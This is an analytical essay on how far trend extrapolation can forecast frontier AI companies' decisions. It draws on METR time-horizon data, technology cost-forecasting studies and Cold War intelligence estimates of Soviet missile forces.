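# The limits of trend extrapolation in forecasting AI developers' decisions

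## What a trend line assumes and what developers decide

Trend extrapolation means forecasting a quantity by fitting a curve to its past values and extending the curve. In much forecasting about artificial intelligence, researchers plot some measure of what AI models can do, or of the money and computing power that go into them, find that it has grown at a fairly steady rate, and read future values off the extended line. It is disputed whether the method also works for the choices of the few companies that build the most capable models, such as what they spend, what they release and to whom, and when they hold something back or stop.

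A forecaster who extended a curve of model capability at the start of 2026 could have predicted the strength of Anthropic's November model exactly, but the forecast would not have covered who could use it. On 9 November Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) describes as one underlying model at one price. Fable 5.2 went on general sale. Mythos 5.2 has fewer safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic offers it only to organisations that pass a verification programme and to some enterprise customers. OpenAI made a comparable choice that month with GPT-6 Cyber, which found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, OpenAI limited it to approved security customers.

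### Fitting and extending the line

The forecaster picks a measure, collects its values with their dates, and takes the logarithm of each value. Taking logarithms turns growth by a constant factor per period into growth by a constant amount, which plots as a straight line called a log-linear trend. The forecaster then fits a line, usually by ordinary least squares (which minimizes the total of the squared vertical gaps between the line and the points), and converts its slope into a doubling time. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) follows these steps for a set of AI metrics, including the computing power that developers use to train frontier models.

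The result is a formula with two numbers to estimate:

x(t) = x0 · 2^(t/d)

Here x0 is the value at the start, t is the time since then, and d is the doubling time in the same units. In base-2 logarithms this reads log2 x(t) = log2 x0 + t/d, so the slope of the line is 1/d. An example with invented numbers:

- Month 0: the measure stands at 10.
- Months 6 and 12: it stands at 20 and 40, so d is 6 months.
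- Month 24: the extended line gives 10 · 2^(24/6) = 160.

Real data scatter around the line, so d is an estimate, and small errors in it compound. The same forecast for month 24 falls to about 108 if the doubling time is 7 months and rises to about 279 if it is 5 months.

Forecasters often use the formula in reverse to estimate when the line will reach a threshold. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) does this with the time horizon. METR, a research non-profit, defines this measure as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The paper extends the fitted line to 8 working hours (a day), 40 (a week), 167 (a month) and 2,000 (a year), and adds that the dates hold only if the trend continues.

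### Three assumptions

One assumption behind a trend line is that the process that produced the data will continue, but the formula has no term for what makes the quantity grow. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical review of METR's chart, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out that release dates play no part in estimating a model's time horizon. They don't dispute that the chart shows exponential growth, but the growth is therefore "entirely empirical", a pattern in the points with no theory behind it.

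*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models how the time horizon trend depends on growth in compute, the processing power used for training and experiments. In the model, if the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of the time horizon also halves, so its doubling time doubles. This result depends on a premise the paper calls contestable, that AI does not speed up its own development through better software alone. Compute grows because companies decide to buy more of it, so if the model is even roughly right, a curve that appears to describe technology depends partly on budget decisions. Progress could also speed up. In *Policy can still work on short timelines*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe a report suggesting that AI has dramatically accelerated Anthropic's development work, along with similar but less alarming evidence from OpenAI.

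Extrapolation also assumes that a measure means the same thing at every point on its scale. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data, which cover 228 software tasks and 26 AI systems, without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a person. They found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take a person about 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains and cover the same distance on the chart. The roughly linear relation also may not hold for tasks longer than those in the current set. Developers can also distort a measure by aiming at it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) raise this as a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.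 Language models largely drafted their RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, and human researchers checked and revised it.

Finally, extrapolation assumes that errors will behave as they did before. The band that forecasters draw around an extended line usually comes from the scatter of past points, so it can be narrow even when the trend is about to change. *The Customer Is the Builder* computes its band by resampling the chosen models 10,000 times, so the band reflects variation among those models but not uncertainty in METR's tasks. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) acknowledge a similar gap in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced the time-horizon series. Their sensitivity analysis excludes future changes in the trend and doubts about whether the tasks resemble real work, the two things to which they attribute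 most of their uncertainty.

*Forecasting in social settings* (Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos, 2020) lists the constancy of patterns among the faulty assumptions of forecasting. It also reports that simple methods tend to suffer less than sophisticated ones when the process behind the data changes, so doubts about whether a pattern will hold do not automatically favour a more elaborate method.

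### Two senses of "linear"

Critics of extrapolation often object that it is "linear", but the debate tends to confuse two senses of the word. In the first sense, a trend is linear if its points fall on a straight line on a graph. A log-linear trend does this only on a logarithmic scale, and on an ordinary scale the same data curve steeply upwards. In the second sense, a system is linear if the whole equals the sum of its parts and its output is proportional to its input, so that doubling the input doubles the output. Kerbel uses the second sense in *Thinking Straight*, an essay from the CIA's journal, when he calls nation-states nonlinear.

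A nonlinear system can produce a nearly straight line on a logarithmic graph for years. One example is growth towards a ceiling K, where the amount added at each moment is proportional to x · (1 − x/K), so doubling x does not double the growth. Suppose x starts at 1, K is one million, and x doubles every six months at first. After six and a half years, the true value is still within 1 per cent of the straight line that extends the early growth. After ten years, the line gives about a million and the true value is about half that. Eighteen months later, the line is more than nine times too high. A forecaster with the first six years of data, and with ordinary measurement noise, could not have told this system from one with no ceiling.

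Conversely, a linear system can produce a curved plot. A weight on an ideal spring is a linear system because the force is proportional to the stretch, but its position over time plots as a wave.

A long, straight trend line can come from a complex industry that responds disproportionately to shocks. Showing that the AI industry is a nonlinear system therefore doesn't show that its trends will fail soon. Moore's law, the steady doubling in the performance of computer circuits, is the obvious example from computing. Communications of the ACM's *Don’t Feel Bad If You Can’t Predict the Future*, a column from about 2012, describes it as a guiding business model that sustained the chip industry for nearly fifty years. Chip companies competed and planned around one another throughout that time, yet the trend held until transistors began to approach the size of a few atoms.

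### Strategic actors and their decisions

A company, unlike a falling rock, is a strategic actor, meaning a person or organisation that considers what others will do when it makes choices and can change course when they act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains the difference with a river and three bridges. One bridge is safe, rocks sometimes fall on another, and cobras live on the third. A traveller can work out that the risk is 10 per cent from the rocks and 20 per cent from the snakes, because watching them for a while reveals how they behave. But if the traveller is a fugitive and an armed pursuer is waiting on the far bank, the bridges' past record is no longer enough, because any good reason for choosing a bridge is also a reason for the pursuer to wait there. The entry adds that a rational solution exists for both of them. Strategic behaviour can therefore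 be predictable, but predicting it takes some knowledge of what each side wants and believes.

A developer decision here means a choice by one of the leading AI companies to release, restrict, delay or pause a model, or to change its own rules. Many of these choices are yes-or-no, and Makridakis and colleagues single out binary decisions, such as whether the US Federal Reserve will raise or lower interest rates, as a case where social forecasts are especially likely to go wrong. They also note that forecasts in social settings can change what happens. This effect is called reflexivity, and it does not occur when predicting a comet's path. For example, a central bank that foresees rising house prices may raise interest rates, and prices then come in below the forecast.

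### Four kinds of target

So it matters a great deal what someone is trying to forecast. Sarma and colleagues separate the moment when a capability first exists, usually inside the company that built it, from its deployment in widely used products and from its effects on society. They mention inputs such as training compute only in a footnote, on the grounds that a given level of input does not determine a level of capability. A slightly different division is more useful for questions about developers. It includes inputs, because companies choose them, and separates the date of a release from its terms.

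| Target | Typical question | Form of the answer | Past data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs (money, compute) | How much compute will the largest training run use next year? | A quantity | A running series, though companies keep part of it private |
| Capability | How long a task will the best model complete half the time? | A quantity | One value for each tested model |
| Release timing | When will a developer ship its next flagship? | A date | The gaps between past releases |
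| Choices to restrict, pause or change rules | Will a developer withhold its next model from the public? | Yes or no, with terms attached | A short list of unlike cases |

The formula applies directly to the first two rows. Spending is also a choice, but forecasters see it as a running total and can fit a line to it. Release timing is an intermediate case. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), an article in a Hindi newspaper, counts the major models that four companies released in 2026 up to 18 November: 14 from OpenAI, 12 from Anthropic, 11 from Google and 7 from Meta. The total is 44, or nearly one a week, and a forecaster could reasonably expect a similar pace next month. The count does not help predict which model will come next or who will get access to it.

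The bottom row has no obvious quantity to take the logarithm of. A forecaster can construct one, such as the number of pauses per year, or can extend a capability curve to the level at which a company has promised to act. Both methods add an assumption that is not in the data. Extending the curve, for example, forecasts a pause only if the company keeps its promise.

### The frontier developers in late 2026

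A frontier developer is one of the few companies that train the most capable AI models. In November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google plainly qualify. All three released new flagships within ten days that month: Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, Google released Gemini 4 Carbon (Hydrogen and Neon followed), and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. In *AI*, a commentator's newsletter, Parekh (2026) calls the frontier a two-horse race between Anthropic and OpenAI, which may be fair on revenue and valuation but understates the quality of Google's models. PYMNTS reports that Fable 5.2 had only just moved past Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent scorecard, and TecAdmin notes that Anthropic's own results show Carbon ahead on one test of automated work.

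It is less clear which other companies belong in the group. Meta belongs in most lists, although its November launch, Muse Ember, was its smallest model. ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026) describes it as built for the routine work that agents repeat all day. Other candidates are xAI, which makes Grok, and the Chinese company Alibaba, which launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November. Depending on which of these are included, a forecaster has to predict the decisions of between three and perhaps six companies.

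### Three views

Forecasters hold roughly three positions on how far down the table trend extrapolation works. Some would extrapolate almost everywhere. They argue that past releases, delays and budget decisions already shaped the data, so the trend line reflects how companies behave as well as how the technology improves. In their view, anyone who predicts a break should say what will cause it.

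Critics from intelligence analysis and complex-systems research distrust the assumption that a trend will continue. Analysts who have watched something move in one direction for years come to expect more of the same, but in a system whose parts adapt to one another, a trend may break without any warning in the earlier data. These critics would treat a long straight trend line as weak evidence about a decision a company has yet to make.

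Others would model the developers themselves, starting from what each one wants, what limits it and what it expects its rivals to do. They prefer conditional forecasts, such as the probability that one company releases a model given that a competitor has just done so. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions because a policymaker can learn little from an unconditional probability about whether any action would change it. But this method requires information about developers' aims and beliefs, which outsiders mostly have to guess.

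## The case for extrapolating: past decisions are already in the trend

The case for extrapolating almost everywhere rests on the combined effect of many decisions. Someone who extends the trend line assumes that the next few years will bring funding rounds, delays and changes of strategy of roughly the same size and variety as those since 2019. On this view, a forecaster doesn't need to predict what Anthropic or OpenAI will do next, much as an insurer can estimate next year's claims without knowing which drivers will crash.

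Even people who distrust trend lines accept part of this argument. Sarma and colleagues want monitoring that can detect discontinuities, but they agree that trends in compute and investment have real predictive value, since compute follows hardware economics and investors are risking their own money.

### A test on 53 technologies

The best statistical support comes from outside AI. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, gathered yearly cost records for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polystyrene and Japanese beer. They dropped 13 whose costs were not clearly falling. For each possible starting year in the other 53 records, they forecast later costs using only the few years before it, then compared the forecasts with the actual costs. This produced 6,391 forecasts, looking up to 20 years ahead.

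Their model is a random walk with drift. Each year's cost, in logarithms, is last year's cost plus a steady drift and a random shock:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the drift and n(t) is the shock, with standard deviation K. A forecaster using an ordinary trend line expects the next value after a bad year to return to the line. In a random walk, the shock persists, and the next year starts from wherever the last one ended. In this model, past decisions are already in the trend in a fairly exact sense, since their average effect is part of μ and their year-to-year variation is part of K.

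The forecaster doesn't know μ, so he or she averages the last m yearly changes and projects that average τ years ahead. The forecast can then miss for two reasons. First, τ new shocks arrive, and because the model treats them as independent their variances add up to τK². Second, the estimated drift is slightly wrong. An average of m changes has variance K²/m, and projecting it τ years ahead multiplies the error by τ and therefore the variance by τ². The total is:

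error variance = K² · (τ + τ²/m)

With m = 5, the bracket is 1.2 at one year ahead, 10 at five years and 30 at ten. When the forecast horizon is longer than the period the data cover, the error in the slope contributes more than the new shocks do. Estimating K from the same few years multiplies these figures by (m−1)/(m−3), which is 2 when m is 5, so the figures for one and five years become 2.4 and 20.

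For transistors, for example, Farmer and Lafond estimate a drift of −0.50 a year and a K of 0.24. Over five years, the expected fall in cost is about twelvefold, and the typical error is a factor of about 2, or nearly 3 after allowing for the uncertainty in K. A forecaster with five years of data could therefore have safely predicted that transistors would get much cheaper, but not a specific price.

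Farmer and Lafond report that the formula describes the real errors well, after they adjusted the formula because good and bad years tended to come in runs. Some of the trends did break, but the breaks were not large or common enough to ruin the forecasts. "Every technology has its own story", they write, but the long-term trends were mostly consistent.

This may not carry over to AI, for two reasons. First, Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on cost data, and nobody has tested it on a comparable collection of capability measures. Second, they used the full records to decide which technologies were improving, and so excluded nuclear power, whose costs rose. A forecaster at the time would not have known to exclude it.

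A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), compares the time trend with Wright's law, which ties cost to the total amount produced. In the vast majority of cases, the two forecasts had errors of similar size and in the same direction. Output depends on what companies decide to build, so this is some evidence that tracking one kind of company decision adds little to a plain time trend.

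### How METR builds its series

The closest thing to such a record for AI capability is METR's time horizon. Kwa and colleagues began with 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest take a person about a second, and one of the eight-hour tasks is to write a much faster version of a program that tests trading strategies. They paid skilled professionals to make timed attempts at most of the tasks, totaling 2,529 hours, and used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. Where they had no usable human time, they estimated one.

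Each AI system then attempts each task about eight times. METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the task's length t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50 per cent time horizon. The other number, β, sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. It also determines how much shorter the 80 per cent horizon is than the 50 per cent horizon, which was a factor of four to six in the original data.

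Finally, Kwa and colleagues fitted a log-linear trend to h by release date and found a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95 per cent interval of 166 to 240. They trust the slope more than any one model's estimated h, because an unusually easy batch of tasks raises the estimates for all models together, which raises the line without changing its slope much.

In January 2026, METR moved to a suite of 228 tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models (METR, 2026). The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31. The doubling time of the horizons depended on both the suite and the starting year.

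| Models included | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, new suite |
|---|---|---|
| All since 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days |

The figures in the first row agree so closely partly because METR kept the original values for models from before 2023. Further down the table, a forecaster who starts the line in 2024 gets a rate more than twice as fast as one who starts it in 2019. Advice to "follow the trend" therefore doesn't settle where to start the line, and Farmer and Lafond's formula shows why that choice matters. A short window follows recent changes but estimates the slope badly, while a long window estimates the slope better but is slower to reflect recent changes.

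### How the forecasts did

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, has a horizon of 60 minutes on the new suite. Claude Opus 4.5 came out 273 days later. A doubling time of 207 days gives a forecast of 60 · 2^(273/207), or about 150 minutes, for its horizon. METR measured 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729.

The forecast got the direction right, but its rate was too low. The trend line would have reached 320 minutes about seven and a half months late. The miss is less clear on the original suite, where the forecast from 56 minutes is 140 and the measured value is 289, with an interval of 110 to 1,268 that includes the forecast. Kwa and colleagues had also noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, and they gave a doubling time of 143 days for that year's models. Using that doubling time would have given a forecast of 225 minutes, well inside the newer interval.

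All of these values predate March 2026, when METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had raised recent models' horizons by up to about 20 per cent. Taking 20 per cent off 320 leaves 256, still far above 150. The choice of tasks in the suite creates more uncertainty, and METR says it can often move a result by a factor of two in either direction. METR measured Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes on all the tasks and 7 hours 11 minutes after removing the publicly available ones.

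A different measure gives a similar result. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. It estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty from 1,324 published scores, assuming that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the two. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year, about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

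They then found that a forecast made in September 2024 would have been slightly too low over the following year. They chose that month as a hard case because reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in steps before answering, were about to appear. Epoch AI, the research group where three of the authors work, keeps the series up to date as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

The third forecast did worse. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* is about the length of the tasks a model can do without first writing out its reasoning. The same team's median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, and the team had estimated 30 minutes for the end of the decade. The team now puts GPT-6 Astra's horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra gets nearly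 everything in the test right, but even its lower end is above the 2028 figure.

All three forecasts were too low, probably because the slope changed. This counts against treating the trend line as a neutral best guess, but it doesn't support those who expected progress to stall. Ho and colleagues find the best fit with a break in April 2024, after which the yearly gain rises from 0.35 to 0.69 units. This would be weak evidence on its own, since their method also detected an acceleration in 38 per cent of simulated histories that contained none. But METR's data show a similar acceleration in the same year.

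### Predicting the bend

Scott Alexander makes this case in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). He accepts that every exponential must eventually become a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off as it nears a ceiling, but he objects that people tend to assume the bend is happening now. The United Nations kept forecasting that falling birth rates would level off, and they kept falling. Almost every year, official forecasts also predicted that new solar installations would level off, but they kept growing.

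His main example concerns METR's chart. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, a preprint dated 9 February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted a sigmoid to 15 leading models. The fit put the inflection point, where growth stops speeding up, at 6 June 2025, eight months before the preprint. A sigmoid is halfway to its ceiling at its inflection point. METR had measured models released around then at roughly 90 to 110 minutes on the original suite, so the implied ceiling is a little over three hours.

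METR's next batch of results, on 20 February, included Opus 4.6, which is now estimated at just under 12 hours. Even without the public tasks, it is at about twice the ceiling. METR's December value for Opus 4.5, 289 minutes, had already been a warning, but the latest of the preprint's 15 models is GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, from November.

The sigmoid had looked like the better fit because its mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. But Ge and colleagues measured the errors in minutes, so missing a three-hour horizon by 20 minutes adds 400 to the total before averaging, while even a tenfold error on GPT-2's two seconds adds almost nothing. A curve fitted this way follows the newest few models closely and is barely affected by the rest. METR fits the logarithms of the horizons, so a tenfold error counts equally anywhere on the chart. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that, for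 this reason, the comparison isn't fair.

Alexander is harsher on the preprint than it deserves. Ge and colleagues say they are not offering a rigorous forecast, and they call continued exponential growth plausible. Their more interesting model multiplies two sigmoids, one for the underlying AI model and one for reasoning. They prove that a product of staggered sigmoids can keep growing roughly exponentially until the last component passes its inflection point, and then levels off. On this account, anyone who extrapolates METR's trend line is assuming that new breakthroughs will keep arriving in time to prevent that leveling off.

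The two-part model also gives nearly the same projections as METR's exponential until about July 2026, so a February result can't distinguish them. The seven-month trend did no better than the simple sigmoid. Extended for a year from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it reaches about 3.4 hours, close to the ceiling that Opus 4.6 exceeded. Forecasters who had switched to the faster, post-2024 trend did better.

METR's series probably won't settle the rest of the dispute. The two models diverge from July, but METR last updated *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

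How long should a trend last if nobody understands its causes? Astral Codex Ten proposes Lindy's law, which says that a process will on average continue for about as long as it already has. If a trend has lasted s years and we have no reason to think we are looking at it at a special moment, the chance that it lasts at least t more is:

s / (s + t)

Alexander dates the AI trend from 2019, so s, its age in years, is 7, and the chance that it ends within two years is 1 − 7/9, or 22 per cent. But his own rule is to count from the last time the trend changed shape. If the slope doubled in the spring of 2024, as anyone extrapolating the faster trend must assume, then s is only about 2 and the chance rises to 50 per cent.

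His list also includes only mistimed bends and leaves out the people who correctly predicted a slowdown. He does mention one real plateau, the airspeed record, which stopped at about 3,500 km/h. He thinks a smart engineer and a smart economist could have seen that coming from the limits of the engines and the lack of money to replace them. The essay does support the extrapolators' demand that anyone predicting a bend name a cause that will operate by the predicted date.

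### Three objections

The most damaging objection is that the forecast depends heavily on the choice of curve. The pseudonymous critic titotal raised it in 2025 against the timeline model behind AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. The model gave a lot of weight to curves that rise faster than an exponential, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before.

Suppose the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. The doubling times are then 6, 5.4, 4.86 and so on, and the infinite series adds up to 60 months, so the horizon becomes infinite after five years, whatever its starting length. With a constant six-month doubling time, it would have grown about a thousandfold by then. After two years, however, the two curves differ by less than a factor of two, which is within METR's error on a single model.

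A January 2026 note by one of the original METR paper's main authors makes much the same point (METR, 2026). In a timelines model from the group behind AI 2027, changing a single parameter for how the doubling time changes can move the arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050. METR avoids fitting a sigmoid for a similar reason. When only the early part of the curve is available, small differences in the data produce wildly different ceilings. This is a good reason to distrust a fitted ceiling, but it doesn't support the view that there is no ceiling.

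The curves disagree much less over a year or so, which supports extrapolation only for forecasts of about that length. Nguyen and Fithian offer some help in choosing a different curve, the one that converts test results into horizons. They compare candidates by how well each predicts results it was not fitted to. That is a better test than how closely a curve fits known points, although it cannot show what happens after the last release date.

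Another objection comes from Epoch AI's own newsletter. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) argues that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI already does at some minimal level, but a poor one for tasks it can't do at all. He reproduces a 2016 table of what AI could and could not do. Programming, mathematics and image generation don't appear in it, and there was no trend in them to extrapolate. Robotics and remote office work were in a similar position when he wrote, because they had no good benchmarks and extrapolating from near-zero scores would have put success decades away or further.

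Erdil would start instead from what the human brain achieves with a known amount of computation, which gives him a cautious estimate of a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2030. The estimate depends heavily on assuming that the computation needed to discover the right algorithm is equally likely to fall at any order of magnitude across a huge range, so his alternative is looser than the method he criticises. His criticism still seems right, and it extends to company behaviour, because a step that no developer has ever taken, like a task that no AI has ever done, provides no past data to extrapolate from.

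The last objection is that we can't tell from a height on the trend line what will happen in the world. METR's author agrees that a horizon of X hours doesn't mean people can hand over every shorter task, since some work is worth automating only at 98 per cent reliability or better, and that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of automation. Horizons were also 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer tasks than for software. When METR's staff tested AI agents on their own coding work, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the agents' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers' times. So an "eight-hour task" may take a newcomer eight hours but the person whose job it is only an hour or so.

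These limits matter for developer decisions because a company considering a restriction will presumably care about what a model can do in use, and a time horizon is only indirect evidence of that.

### What the case claims about decisions

A simple calculation gives the claim some support. Suppose every developer stopped work for two months and then resumed at the old pace. With a seven-month doubling time, the horizon at any later date would be 18 per cent lower than it would have been without the pause. METR's uncertainty about a single model is usually around a factor of two, so the pause would be nearly invisible on the chart. A six-month pause by every developer would lower the horizon by 45 per cent, which is still about the size of that uncertainty. With an 89-day doubling time, a two-month pause would lower the horizon by a little under 40 per cent, which would still be hard to see.

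If only one company pauses, the effect is smaller still, because the chart follows the best model available and a rival's model can be the next point. Ho and colleagues found the ten most capable models within about 0.2 units of one another, or four to five months of progress at the average rate. But this kind of replacement is fairly new. Of the 15 models that Ge and colleagues used, 11 came from OpenAI, including all of those released before June 2024. For its first five years, METR's trend therefore largely reflected one company's choices rather than an average over many companies.

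Some decisions do change the slope. Ge and colleagues attribute much of the recent progress to training models to reason, which began with OpenAI's o1, and Ho and colleagues think reasoning models probably explain their low forecast. The timing doesn't quite fit, since the estimated break comes about five months before OpenAI released o1-preview. But if the attribution is even partly right, a research choice that started at one company helped to double the rate of progress. Somebody else may have been about to try it, as an extrapolator would argue, but the trend line doesn't show that.

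The case for extrapolating is defensible if it claims only that individual decisions rarely affect the aggregate trend much, at least over a year or two and for decisions no larger than those in the record. This doesn't imply that extrapolation can predict the decisions themselves, and it gives reason to doubt that it can. If a two-month pause hardly moves the curve, then the curve contains hardly any information about whether there was one, and a forecaster who wants to know whether there will be another needs other evidence.

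## The critique from intelligence analysis

Intelligence agencies have spent decades looking for that other kind of evidence about rival governments. Their customers want to know what a few people meeting in private will decide to do, which is much the same question people ask about an AI company's next move. American analysts have a long record of answering it, and several have written candidly about their errors. They came to trust extrapolation for some questions and distrust it for others.

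### Why analysts miss breaks

Bobby W., a CIA analyst, gives the fullest recent version of the critique in *The Limits of Prediction* (2019), published in the agency's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*. Bobby W. first concedes that analysts are usually right when they predict what a government will do from what it has done before. Suppose an invented country, Farlandia, has answered past airstrikes with terrorist attacks by proxies, and its leaders seem as willing to take risks as ever. Analysts will predict the same response to the next airstrike, and they will probably be right. Most intelligence forecasts are of this kind and cover only the near future.

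Analysts who are repeatedly right come to expect that things will carry on as before. A high accuracy rate can hide this problem. Suppose a government changes course in 5 of 100 cases. An analyst who always predicts no change is right 95 per cent of the time but misses all five changes. A colleague who catches three of the five but raises ten false alarms is right only 88 per cent of the time, although a minister might well prefer the colleague.

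Even analysts who see that a break in a trend is becoming more likely can't say when it will come. They could warn that al-Qaeda's plots were growing more sophisticated without being able to name the day of the attack on the Twin Towers. They could also warn that the Middle East was volatile, but could not foresee that a Tunisian street vendor would set himself on fire and start unrest across the region.

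Bobby W. traces this partly to the subject matter. Leaders often don't know what they will do until they have to do it, and what a government does also depends on many other people. A senior analyst told Bobby W. that he couldn't predict what a foreign country would do even if he sat in on its cabinet meeting. Short forecasts work because governments have inertia, but accuracy falls steeply beyond a few years.

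Some of these premises are stronger than others. Probably nobody can name the day of a revolution, but a forecaster can give it a 2 per cent chance each month. Over many such forecasts, we can check whether the events happen about as often as predicted. Bobby W. quotes Nassim Taleb and Mark Blyth's claim that nobody can measure the probabilities of political events scientifically, but later recommends that agencies review how well their analysts' probabilities match what happens. If that review makes sense, the claim is too strong.

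An official study had earlier made a similar critique. In 1983 William Casey, the Director of Central Intelligence, set up a Senior Review Panel to study the judgments that had preceded major historical surprises. The panel traced the most serious errors to single-outcome forecasts, which commit to one future and leave the reader unprepared for any other. As Bobby W. quotes the panel, analysts had taken that future from the "prevailing wisdom of the times", which resulted in a "prejudice toward continuity". By March 1984 a CIA course for analysts, *Intelligence Successes and Failures* (1984), included a 90-minute session on the causes of failure the panel had identified.

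The panel chose its cases because each had ended in a surprise, so it could find a prejudice toward continuity behind the failures but could not count how often the same prejudice had produced a correct estimate. Reviewers who know the outcome also find it hard to imagine other outcomes. The Center for the Study of Intelligence, the CIA's research arm, concludes from experiments on this hindsight bias that analysts overrate their own judgments and others underrate them.

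### Capabilities and intentions, secrets and mysteries

Military analysts distinguish a rival's capabilities (what it can do) from its intentions (what it plans to do). Capabilities are easier to estimate because analysts can count missiles and time aircraft. US Army colonel Frank Smith (2016) writes in *The Importance of Why* that American analysts in the Second World War fell into the habit of estimating intentions from capabilities. Their Cold War successors added regression lines, which worked because Soviet forces followed their doctrine closely. But inferring intentions from capabilities is reliable only for ruling out actions, such as firing long-range missiles a country doesn't have. A country that has the missiles may never fire them.

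Gregory Treverton, in his foreword to Moore's *Sensemaking* (2011), distinguishes puzzles, which already have a definite answer, from mysteries, which don't yet have one. The number of Soviet nuclear missiles was a puzzle. Whether North Korea would agree to end its nuclear programme was a mystery, because not even its leader knew. Intelligence writers often call the hidden answers to puzzles "secrets", a word that fits companies better.

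Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates office from 1952 to 1967, drew the same distinction much earlier. His *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964) uses Soviet bombers as an example. Some Soviet official knew exactly how many Bison bombers existed, so the Americans were estimating an existing fact. No one could know the size of the bomber force five years later in the same way, because Soviet leaders might not have decided it yet or might change their minds. Kent suggests asking a friend about his plans for next year's holiday, writing down the answer, and comparing it with what he says a year later.

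Better spying can uncover a secret, but for a mystery an analyst can only describe the possible outcomes and estimate how likely each one is. A mystery becomes a secret as soon as somebody makes the decision it depends on, and outsiders may not notice the change.

When faced with either a secret or a mystery, analysts tend to assume that a rival sees the situation and weighs the risks as they do. This error, which they call mirror-imaging, affected American missile forecasts during the Cold War, some of which we can compare with what the Soviet Union built.

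### Counting Soviet missiles

After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American officials expected it to deploy intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) faster than the United States could. It didn't, and the "missile gap" became the standard example of an exaggerated threat. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter thought people had drawn the wrong lesson from it. His *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974) points out that in the same years the Americans greatly underestimated how many shorter-range missiles the Soviets would aim at Europe. For 1963 the two errors roughly cancelled out, so the Americans had the total number of missiles about right even though they were badly wrong about the mix.

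Mirror-imaging explains a good part of this. *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (The Strategy Bridge, 2022) recounts that American planners feared a surprise nuclear attack like Pearl Harbor, while Soviet leaders remembered the German invasion of 1941 and worried first about central Europe. Khrushchev also encouraged the error by exaggerating the size of his ICBM programme. Extrapolation contributed little to the error, because there were almost no past ICBM deployments to extrapolate from.

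The next decade is a better test. Wohlstetter collected 51 long-range forecasts of Soviet missile and bomber numbers from the US Secretary of Defense's annual statements and compared them with later official counts. Each forecast gave a low and a high figure.

| Soviet force | Forecasts | Midpoint above actual | High figure above actual | Average midpoint as share of actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
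| ICBM launchers | 11 | 0 | 2 | 67% |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 15 | 1 | 3 | 74% |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 1 | 2 | 91% |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 0 | 2 | 77% |

The low figure never exceeded the real number, and the high figure exceeded it in only 9 of 51 forecasts. Many of the forecasts cover the same build-up from successive years, so they aren't 51 independent tests, but they clearly tended to be too low.

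Wohlstetter then separated the launchers the Soviets had already started building from those they had not. The Americans could see the construction sites, and they knew that an ICBM launcher took about a year and a half to finish and a submarine-based one about two and a half. Their estimates of the launchers already under way were on average within 3 per cent of the real number. Nearly all the error was in their forecasts of launchers not yet begun, where the real increase was about three times the forecast for ICBMs and twice the forecast for submarine-launched missiles.

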